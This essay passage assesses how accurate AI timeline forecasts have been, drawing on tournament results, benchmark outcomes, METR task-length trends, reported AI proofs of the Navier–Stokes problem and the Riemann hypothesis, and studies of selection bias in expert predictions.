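Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but many of these forecasters have also answered questions about the next few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament that supplied Hadshar's inputs for Cotra's model, with 169 experts and superforecasters taking part. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025.

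Four of the questions were about AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%.

Later rounds followed the same pattern. In late 2025 LEAP asked how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved a different problem, three in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those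 models combined. That is a fair objection to the size of the jump, but GPT-5.2 still reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. If the 80% figure has since doubled every 3.6 months, the recent rate for the task length that METR tracks, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

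Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked about the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those who gave low figures thought such problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that current methods couldn't supply. A year later, as Williams reports, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

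Online forecasters were no better. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that the hypothesis would be solved in about 2035. As recently as July, the forecast had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't update their forecasts, so they probably expected a slightly earlier date. Some questions also have conditions that make the forecast date later. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters, but it requires an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Several LEAP experts likewise gave low figures because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize.

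Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also overestimated some progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". The median of all forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

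### Forecasts of faster research

The forecasts for 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, and hardly any survey has covered that directly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot study with eight experts and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress at three times the old pace. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

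METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. So the groups nearly agreed about what such a result would mean, and had differed mostly on whether to expect it. They still disagreed about the effects on society. Experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, a median chance above 18%, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration didn't close that gap.

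With eighteen participants, one or two people can change the median a lot. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, also doesn't settle the question, because it is less than three times, covers only one company, and uses a different measure of progress.

### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

People often suspect that forecasters predict superhuman AI will arrive when it suits them. According to one version of this suspicion, the Maes-Garreau law, they expect the technology just before their own deaths, in time for it to save them.

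Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, using a database of 95 dated predictions made since 1950. For 55 of them, they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of those dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About nine would have fallen there if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that point, so the result gives the idea almost no support. The test doesn't cover the looser suspicion that people prefer any date they will live to see, which a young researcher's prediction of "in twenty years" would fit.

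Armstrong and Sotala found a preference for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. About a third of the predictions fell in that range, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date twenty years away is convenient for predictors because it is close enough to make the work seem important but far enough away that they will have moved on before anyone checks.

However, forecasters can reason well and still keep predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away. If it has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, the median wait is twenty years, however many years have already passed without it. But the accumulated record should have worried people. If the chance had been 3.4% every year since 1956, there would be only a 9% chance of having no human-level AI by 2026. The forecasters who said twenty years were probably too optimistic, but they may just have been unlucky.

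The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, and several people, including Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures by group:

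| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, as Armstrong warned, but the groups now look quite different. The error doesn't affect the lifetime test, which used only the predictors' ages.

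### Do insiders' dates reflect who joins the field?

The corrected table fits a second suspicion, that people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. If so, a survey of AI researchers partly measures the optimism that brought them into the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that researchers working on general intelligence gave median dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, whose dates were in turn earlier than those of outsiders. It treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, because insiders' better knowledge may explain part of the difference. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* puts the effect of selection at less than a few decades and the effect of publishing mostly early dates at less than one decade.

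In the 2022 tournament, AI experts expected more progress in AI than superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth. This is not good evidence that they knew more, because climate experts also expected more progress in their own field and were less accurate than the superforecasters. The climate experts thought clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters thought $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. Specialists in both fields leaned towards rapid progress, and whether that made them more accurate depended on how fast their field advanced.

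The 2026 medians give less evidence that selection into the field affects forecasts. Most of the superforecasters don't work in AI, yet their median is three years earlier than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. Either selection matters less than it did in the old data, or the panelists now all follow the same news.

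Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. People at these companies see unreleased models, which is a reason to trust them, but they also chose to work there, so they may not be impartial. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share is weak evidence about researchers in general, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion", and recruited others through personal contacts.

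### How much weight a median deserves

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so we can't correct their dates by always moving them the same way. Simon and Good were too early by decades, while recent panels have been too late by years. The early dates were for machines that could do everything, and the recent ones were mostly for tests that a program can mark. If AI keeps advancing much faster on checkable tasks than on the rest, the panels could continue to be too pessimistic about benchmarks and still turn out to be too optimistic about what AI will do by 2050.

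Forecasters also change their dates in response to news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the same individuals over time, which avoids the problem of surveying different people each time. Their dates mostly moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, and everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project's dates also moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. A careful forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next change, because they could make that change now. Prediction markets can overshoot too. Mowshowitz thinks one market overreacted when its odds of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof.

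A median date is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone with no other evidence, but a poor guide to the exact year. Extending a measured trend, where one exists, has worked at least as well as asking people. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, similarly concluded that models do better than expert judgement, although Cotra's median of about 2050 shows that a model can be wrong because it relies on a bad guess. The 2026 medians are also already old, because the panel answered before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results and before METR's report on Anthropic. Anyone who agreed with the panel in May therefore has good reason to expect an earlier date now.

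The panel's probabilities are more useful than its median for the question of a human lifetime. They imply somewhat less than a 20% chance by 2036, when someone born in the year of the Dartmouth workshop turns eighty, and about 80% by the end of the century, within the lifetime of a child born in 2026. A twenty-year error in the median would substantially change the 2036 figure but not the end-of-century one. If the whole distribution moved ten years earlier, the chance by 2036 would rise to about 30%.

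The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the panellists who are most accurate on short-range questions and then look at their other beliefs. This may not reveal much about long-range risks, because in its 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The next batch of answers is due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.
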